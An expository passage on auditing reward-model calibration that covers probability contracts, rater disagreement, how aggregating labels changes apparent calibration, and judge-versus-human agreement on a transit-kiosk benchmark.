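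An auditor can use stored probabilities to detect a changed threshold immediately, but not a changed definition of "good". If raters receive new instructions to overlook missing caveats, a reward model retrained on their labels can be perfectly calibrated to the looser standard. To detect this, the auditor can keep a fixed set of answers with their original labels and ask raters to label them again under the new instructions.

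*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a proposal to record such commitments in a "probability contract". The contract names a calibration measure and its limit (such as an ECE of at most 0.05), the population it covers, how often someone checks it, and what happens if the check fails. Because a constant score can satisfy a limit on ECE, the contract should also limit the Brier score. The guide also suggests refitting the correction with 50 to 200 labels after the data changes, but showing that the refitted scores meet an ECE limit of 0.05 would take many more labels.

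### When raters disagree

All of these checks compare the reward model with human judgement, and people often disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that some rule has already settled their disagreements. Li and colleagues instead define the correct probability as the chance that a randomly chosen rater would prefer an answer. They argue that reporting this probability makes a system easier to audit, because a single verdict leaves out the minority's view.

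Under that definition, whether a reward model appears calibrated depends on how the auditor combines labels. Suppose that 62% of raters approve of each answer in a large set and the reward model gives every answer 0.62. If one random rater labels each answer, 62% of the labels are "good" and the model is perfectly calibrated. If three raters vote on each answer, the majority says "good" for 68% of the answers. If a hundred vote, the majority says "good" for nearly all the answers, and the same model's scores appear far too low.

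With one label per answer, an auditor also can't distinguish divided opinion from the reward model's own uncertainty. The approval rate would be 62% whether 62% of raters approved of each answer or all raters approved of the same 62% of answers and rejected the rest. Only in the second case could a better model predict the labels more accurately, by separating the approved answers from the rejected ones. Two raters per answer would agree 53% of the time in the first case and always in the second, so an auditor needs repeated labels for at least part of the sample.

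How reliable a judge looks also depends on who the raters are. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for information kiosks in transit systems, compared a judge with two people on 100 ratings. The measure was weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The judge's agreement was moderate with the benchmark's author (0.53) but no better than chance with an independent annotator (0.02). The two people scored 0.25 with each other.

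Averages over raters can hide the same problem. If 90% of one group and 34% of another approve of an answer, and the groups are the same size, a probability of 0.62 is right for the whole population but wrong for each group. A verdict of "pass" matches the first group's view. The probability at least indicates disagreement, but an auditor needs labels that record each rater's group to see who disagrees.
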